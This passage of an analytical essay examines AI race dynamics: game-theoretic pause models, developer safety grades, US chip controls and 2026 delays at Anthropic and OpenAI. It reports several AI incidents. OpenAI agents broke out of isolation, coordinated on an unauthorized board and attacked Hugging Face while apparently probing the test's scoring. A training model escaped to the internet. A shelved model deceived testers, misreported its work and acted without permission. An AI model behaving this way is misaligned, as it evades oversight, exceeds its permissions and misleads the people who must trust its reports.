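- **The cost of lost control** (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe is. Both states then get −*C*. At *C* = 2, a catastrophe is twice as far below a total defeat as a safe win is above it.
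- **Uncertainty** is meant to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas one state always wins, however, so it works more like luck, making the leader's advantage less decisive.

The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a state that races wins and zero if a state that pauses wins. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys. Typical forecasts put the chance of human extinction at about 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of similarly extreme outcomes. Experts in an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

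These assumptions lead to four situations:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it wants to win |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. These figures assume the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. At the higher level, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing improves a state's chances less. Restraint is therefore much harder when states believe that a little extra speed will decide the race.

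### Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races

Opponents of a domestic pause fear subversion most. It can arise only when the leader is well ahead. If uncertainty is at the lower level and the winner takes all, the leader needs at least a 79 percent chance of winning an even contest. It can then risk pausing, while the laggard sees racing as its only real chance.

The following example uses the model's formulas with a leader that would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, and with *C* set at 2:

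| Leader | Laggard | Leader wins | Risk of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Pauses | Races | 62% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Races | Pauses | 97% | 15% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Races | Races | 88% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. So the leader pauses, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The main warning about delay at home is that it helps a rival win, and that happens here even though both states understand the risks perfectly.

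But the risk of catastrophe is still lower when the leader pauses (6 percent) than when both race (15 percent), because the leader usually wins anyway and now does so safely. A pause that helps a less careful competitor can therefore reduce the total risk, as long as the leader keeps a good chance of winning.

The leader's pause would increase the total risk if the laggard were much more reckless than the leader. In this example, with the laggard's speed unchanged, a win by the laggard would have to carry more than a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. A smaller lead would lower that figure. The case against pausing therefore requires evidence of how careless the rival is, as well as evidence that it would keep going.

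Subversion can also end without the leader racing. The laggard would pause too if it rated the harm from losing control above about 3.6 instead of 2, or if it expected a safe loser to get at least 34 percent of what the winner gets. A leader could try to arrange the latter by promising to share the benefits, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but the laggard would have to believe the promise.

However, the model optimistically assumes that a state that pauses can still win the race and then build superintelligence with no risk. A real pause might leave a lot of danger, which would make it less attractive. An indefinite ban would also differ from the pause in the model, because a state that never built superintelligence could not win.

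### How far two-player models can be trusted

Both models have only two players, which strengthens the case for restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will. If it instead had five rivals that decided independently, and any one of them could ruin the arrangement by racing, it would need to see about a 64 percent chance of restraint from each. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the figure would be 80 percent. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs could have competed at the frontier, but the United States alone now has several companies that can.

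Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a market of competing firms and find that, above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's inference that rational players will avoid a race once they understand how dangerous it is. Their inference is more convincing for two governments that can control their own companies than for a dozen companies acting alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances.

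The size of the danger is also uncertain, but governments act on their estimate of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of losing control of AI is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 28 countries acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. In a later poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

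This is better evidence about experts and voters than about the people who would decide. One of the examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. Leaders who face an election within four years may also care more about falling behind during their own term than about a catastrophe after it.

Differences in belief can matter more than the average level of concern. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues use one cost for both states. If one state puts the cost of lost control at 9 and an equally capable state puts it at 1, then under the formulas the first pauses and the second races. The outcome is the same as in Subversion, although neither state has a lead. Most of the evidence that concern is rising comes from the United States and Europe. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but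 its signature doesn't show how much risk its leaders would accept to win.

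## Whether the rival would be less careful

A delay can let a less careful competitor win only if one is close behind the leader. People in Washington who warn of this usually mean China. They tend to assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and that its developers would take more risks than American ones.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, thinks the race with China is largely rhetoric. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which point to China when they want to avoid regulation. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The leaders wanted AI to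 help move the economy away from low-cost exports, so they concentrated on getting businesses to use it.

One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors added newer evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't tried to centralize the country's computing power, which a large state project would require.

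The same article describes how American companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. He told AFP in September 2026, in a story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the automobile than to a "god-in-a-box". In this view, AI brings huge benefits and regulation can keep it manageable. A government that thinks this way has little reason to accept a high risk of disaster to finish first. But Tse added that recent jumps in AI's abilities, several alarming incidents and the automation of AI development had made the technology a higher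 priority. China's spy chief warned that same week that AI could endanger national security. That concern could lead to more caution, or to the race that Americans already believe is under way.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports that Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence and plans models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, up to four times as many as its current best model has. Alibaba (2026) also announced progress in recursive self-improvement. During a month of fully automated runs, its Qwen3.8-Max model completed 33 cycles of experiments and corrections, raising its score on the Artificial Analysis index from 40 to 45. This is a small version of the automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

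Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had a commercial reason to sound ambitious, and the company's shares rose 5 percent that day. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Even so, Alibaba says it is already training its next model, so it has begun to act on its plans.

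The evidence suggests that at least one large Chinese company is trying to build superintelligence, but that the Chinese government is not racing to do so. A company could overtake an American leader that slowed down, even without an order from Beijing. The fear of a Chinese winner would be more serious if the state joined in, because a company acting alone can't command the whole country's chips.

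### How developers compare on published safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fullest comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven experts, including one based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. An overall score of 4.0 is an A, and anything below about 0.7 is an F. The "existential safety" column covers plans and research for keeping control of far more capable AI.

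| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
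| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. That supports the usual assumption, but xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, so the less careful competitor could be American.

The index depends mainly on public information, so a company that does good safety work in private can look careless. Of the three Chinese companies it grades, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. The index doesn't grade Moonshot, which has the best Chinese model and is therefore the Chinese developer closest to overtaking the Americans.

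A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis also measures disclosure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

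These numbers are low, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so the count probably includes many minor ones that few developers anywhere would test thoroughly. The lack of full danger tests for any frontier model is better evidence of a difference, because the leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

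Chinese developers also face stricter government rules in some respects. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, an earlier edition of the safety index, from December 2025, credited China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports with giving its companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators. But SemiAnalysis points out that the binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users. China's latest safety framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities, but it doesn't give developers any duties that increase with a model's capability.

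China also lacked an obvious equivalent of the government bodies that test models in Britain and the United States. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

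Some signs of change have appeared since then. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September and October 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. The July grades would not reflect any of this.

The newest comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. That is useful to customers, but a developer whose model refuses every request for a weapon could still struggle to control a more powerful system.

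### How careful the leaders are

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company, but it was only a C+. No company did better than D+ on existential safety. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the grades on June 3, a month before one of the industry's most serious known failures.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that its inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

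Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified "reward hacking" as a main cause. Reward hacking means that a system raises its score without doing the task as its developers meant. Chinese developers face the same problem. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described it as an inevitable result of training a model for a long time toward an imperfect goal.

Chinese companies have not reported anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack. Their technical papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had, and some that crashed internal systems, but none that escaped a properly secured test environment or attacked an outside organization. This could mean that Chinese developers are more careful, have less capable agents, or do not disclose their worst accidents.

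Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, suspects that outsiders might never hear of such an accident in China. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. No comprehensive federal law required OpenAI to tell the public either, but it did. Counting known accidents would therefore make the more open country look more dangerous.

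Anthropic, the company with the best grades, had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals it had not intended. In a review published in October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

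This weakens the case for keeping the most careful developer in front regardless of the consequences. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, they will become less safe as they improve, and Anthropic is improving them quickly. If the leader would probably lose control of its AI too, who wins becomes less important, and having time for somebody to work out how to keep control becomes more important.

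The leaders have also been lowering their own standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade the companies, said in a comment on the index's web page that developers were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

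### Whether falling behind makes a competitor careless

Some of the companies that weakened their promises cited what competitors might do, which suggests that competition partly determines how careful a developer is. In the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose models all outscore China's best, also have the four highest safety scores. Companies that are behind may take less care because they are trying to catch up, or because they have less money for safety teams. Nine companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

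An experiment can separate them, at least in a simplified race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

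Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, far more than players could earn from the rounds in a race of typical length. But a winner who had taken risks might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

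Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Neither effect they had predicted appeared. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their scores on a separate test of how much they liked taking risks did not predict their choices.

The table shows how two circumstances changed the odds that a player would choose Unsafe. The figures are converted from the coefficients of five statistical models. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and a figure below 1 means they fell. In the models with interactions, the effect of being behind applies when both players had just chosen Safe.

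| Statistical model | Rival had just chosen Unsafe | Player was one step further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Simple, plus the player's first choice | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| With interactions | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| With interactions, plus the player's first choice | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| With interactions, allowing for riskier and safer pairs | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The paper's title overstates its evidence on falling behind. Of the five figures in the last column, only the fourth is statistically significant by the usual test, and only barely (p = 0.048). In the simple models, being behind is associated with fewer Unsafe choices, perhaps because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being behind made another Unsafe choice slightly less likely.

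Players responded more clearly to what their rivals did. In every model, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe after the other player had done so, but the link was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance once the analysis allowed for some pairs being riskier overall. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their method can't show that one move caused the next.

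The game's rules may have encouraged players who were behind to gamble. Only players who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had no reason to fear one when choosing Unsafe. In a real race, a developer far behind could still cause an accident that harmed itself and everyone else. The players were also individuals, nearly half of them from South Africa, who risked a small payment and didn't have to answer to voters, generals or a safety team.

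### What this would mean for delaying a rival

If states behave like this, chip controls and sabotage could make a rival less careful. Whether delaying the rival still reduces total risk depends on how much it improves the leader's chances.

Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent if the leader wins and 40 percent if the rival wins. The total risk is 19 percent. If delaying the rival raises the leader's chance of winning to 85 percent without making the rival less careful, the total falls to 14.5 percent. The rival's risk would have to rise from 40 to 70 percent to cancel the benefit.

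A much smaller increase in the rival's risk would cancel out the benefit of a weaker delay. If the delay raised the leader's chance of winning only to 75 percent, the benefit would disappear once the rival's risk reached 46 percent. The delays most likely to backfire are therefore those that alarm a rival but leave it with a real chance of winning. If a losing rival could also cause a disaster, an even smaller loss of caution would cancel out the benefit. The leader might, however, use its longer lead to reduce its own risk, which would make the delay more worthwhile.

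There isn't yet good evidence of how Chinese developers respond to being held back. Between December 2025 and July 2026, DeepSeek's grade in the safety index fell from D to F, and Z.ai's from D to D-. But xAI, which faces no American chip controls, also dropped from D to F. Z.ai has postponed releases since the controls on rented chips tightened in the fall, which could be because it preferred waiting to cutting corners or because it had too few chips.

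If competitors mostly copy each other, as the experiment more strongly suggests, the leader's behavior could matter more than the size of its lead. American companies that abandon their safety promises would give Chinese companies a reason to do the same. Official talk of a race might also give them a reason. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

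## What delays have achieved and cost so far

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI since 2022 by restricting access to advanced chips. The restrictions have made it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models, but those companies have usually stayed within a year of their American competitors. Delays to leading American developers are more recent, and none has put a Chinese developer ahead. The best-known delays lasted from 11 days to about seven weeks.

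### How the chip controls work

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips. American companies design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Since October 7, 2022, anyone sending such chips to China has needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The original rule also restricted supplies for Chinese chip factories and supercomputers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). It extended American control to some goods made abroad, since otherwise a factory in Taiwan could have shipped the chips to China without a license.

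In December 2024, BIS tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and blacklisted another 140 organizations. Its stated goal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for AI. The controls are therefore meant to limit both the chips China can buy today and those it can make later.

Washington has sometimes relaxed the controls. In mid-2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. In January 2026, BIS began to consider each license application for better chips such as the H200 on its merits, instead of presuming it would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. These reversals make the effect of the controls hard to measure, because the restrictions on Chinese developers kept changing.

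### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Some Chinese buyers broke the rules. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion entered the country in the few months after April 2025. Others may have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traces that opening to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. A year later, BIS clarified that exporters need a license to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. This requirement dated from 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

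Renting chips abroad seemed legal. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in a foreign data center, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

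Distillation gave Chinese developers another way to make up for missing chips. In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. But a person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to copy (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). If that is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defenses partly shift the copying to their competitors.

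### The November rule on rented chips

BIS closed most of the rental route on November 19, 2026. Its new rule requires suppliers and data center operators to get a license if they know the chips will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that share work count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across linked sites.

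The rule applies worldwide. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them out this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already renting to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case. The rule's legal basis may be weak. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over them. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed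 BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split between agencies.

Moonshot has the most to lose, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It usually leaves six months between major releases. According to a person familiar with its operations, it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all foreign computing power, and data centers in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The same person expects the next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. On the usual schedule it would have arrived in January.

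A slower release schedule would widen the average gap between Moonshot and the American frontier even if each new model were as competitive at launch as the last. Suppose each flagship launches *g* months behind. With a release every six months, the gap grows to *g* + 6 months before the next launch and averages *g* + 3. With a release every 12 months, it grows to *g* + 12 and averages *g* + 6, which is three months more. Smaller updates in between, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reduce this effect, while training K4 on fewer chips would increase it.

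Moonshot's forecast depends on losing all its foreign computing power, which may not happen. BIS could grant some licenses, and small rentals remain legal. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, though large rentals there need a license too. But the rule seems to be having an effect. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centers now have spare computing power.

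Z.ai's missed deadline is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on chip shortages, but one of The Business Times' sources attributed it partly to better defenses against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters but, the company says, performs like a model with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If so, better design is making up for some of the missing chips.

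### What the controls have done to Chinese models

The gap between American and Chinese models isn't enough to measure what the controls achieved. Epoch AI has recorded an average gap of seven months, but its record starts in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. IFP estimates that America's greater computing power would be worth a 13-month lead without distillation. That is closer to measuring the controls' effect, but part of the computing advantage comes from American companies' much larger budgets, which they would have had without the controls.

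Evidence of trouble is clearer for running models than for training them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, outperformed some American rivals on tests, but the service was so slow that the company publicly acknowledged complaints. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. Mint concluded that the chip shortage had hurt Chinese developers most in running models.

The shortage also gave Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can let foreign companies with Nvidia chips run its model. Mint gives this as part of the reason Chinese developers publish so much. The controls may therefore have helped spread capable models to small groups that could never have trained one, including some far less careful than any Chinese company. But Chinese developers have other reasons to publish and might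 have done so without the controls.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation has a quicker effect than limiting chips, because developers use other models' outputs mainly to refine a model they have already built. Limits on rented chips matter more for pretraining, the long first stage when a new flagship model gains its basic abilities, so the November rule may have its largest effect on models due in 2027.

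Even slowing Chinese developers a lot wouldn't necessarily give Anthropic more time for safety, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are closer behind it than the Chinese developers are.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

China's government and companies have more reason to develop their own chips if they can't rely on buying American ones. So far, Chinese factories haven't produced adequate replacements. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argued in a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that Huawei was probably stuck at the 7-nanometer generation of chipmaking and couldn't keep packing more transistors into each chip. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, combined two older processors in one package. Its specifications were slightly worse than those of the H100, which the United States has kept from China since 2022,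 and McGuire thought the real difference was larger.

McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, so he has an interest in showing that the controls work. But Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, also thinks the Chinese chip industry is struggling to supply enough capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year, when it should become clear whether systems built on Huawei's chips can reliably sustain a long training run.

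Total computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their quality, McGuire explains, so China could catch up with the United States by making many more chips, even if each one is weaker. The limits on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent this.

DeepSeek and Z.ai are already working with Huawei, and DeepSeek is rewriting software it built for Nvidia's chips. Chan expects companies that have made this change to have a head start under the new rule. He also expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The controls are therefore more likely to help the United States if the most important part of the race takes place in the next two or three years. If the race lasts a decade, the United States may have used up its leverage early and given Huawei many customers that it would otherwise have had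 to win from Nvidia.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and lost permission to offer it to foreigners on June 12. At 1 p.m. that day, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Axios source quoted by Demir (2026). The source also said the government had tested Fable and approved its release. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

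The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration about a jailbreak the day before. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), officials feared that hostile users could exploit it.

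Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too. The company argued that withdrawing models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the danger justified the order.

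In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported, and Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic promised to let federal testers examine future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. These arrangements may be useful, but the two sides could have agreed on them without taking the models away from customers.

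No competitor seems to have gained a lasting lead from the interruption. Customers could still use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or switch to another company, but Bove judged that the models' return restored things to how they had been two weeks earlier. The directive can hardly explain the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released later in July, because a model of that size takes more than a few weeks to build.

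### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed down because of its own accidents and test results. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On August 7 it said its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at the "critical" level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

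OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for doing tasks well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when it described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring is a permanent expense, using about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks.

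The August pause did not let a competitor pull ahead. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and said it was better than Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But Astra was already far along when the pause began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones, Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

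Liu also reported suspicions that a safety pause could be a cover for disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference. OpenAI had earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion. Slowing down was therefore a commercial risk for OpenAI, but a company trailing its competitor might also want an excuse for slow progress.

The new safeguards failed on September 20. A research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause such activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

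This time OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company restarted reinforcement learning on October 1 after adding safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI later described a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Both pauses improved security, but in October METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

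### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

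Mint describes a trade-off behind these faults. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. More time may help developers find a better balance, which they couldn't do just by strengthening external restrictions on the model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

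By late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's best public model. If OpenAI's September 3 claim was correct, Anthropic had overtaken it in less than three months. OpenAI says it accepted competitive losses by pausing in September, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). But Anthropic might have moved ahead even without the pause, since the two companies' models were close and both were releasing new ones quickly.

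If the delays did cause OpenAI to lose first place, it lost to a company that was at least as careful. Anthropic had a higher grade than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. It was also slowing some of its own work, having postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

### Why a few weeks prove little about a year

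All these delays were much shorter than the American lead over China. The table compares them with longer delays. Its last column estimates how much longer the tasks that a competitor's AI can complete would become during each delay, based on METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Delay | Share of a six-month lead | Growth in a competitor's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 6% | 7% |
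| 14 days (OpenAI, August) | 8% | 9% |
| 19 days (Anthropic, June) | 10% | 13% |
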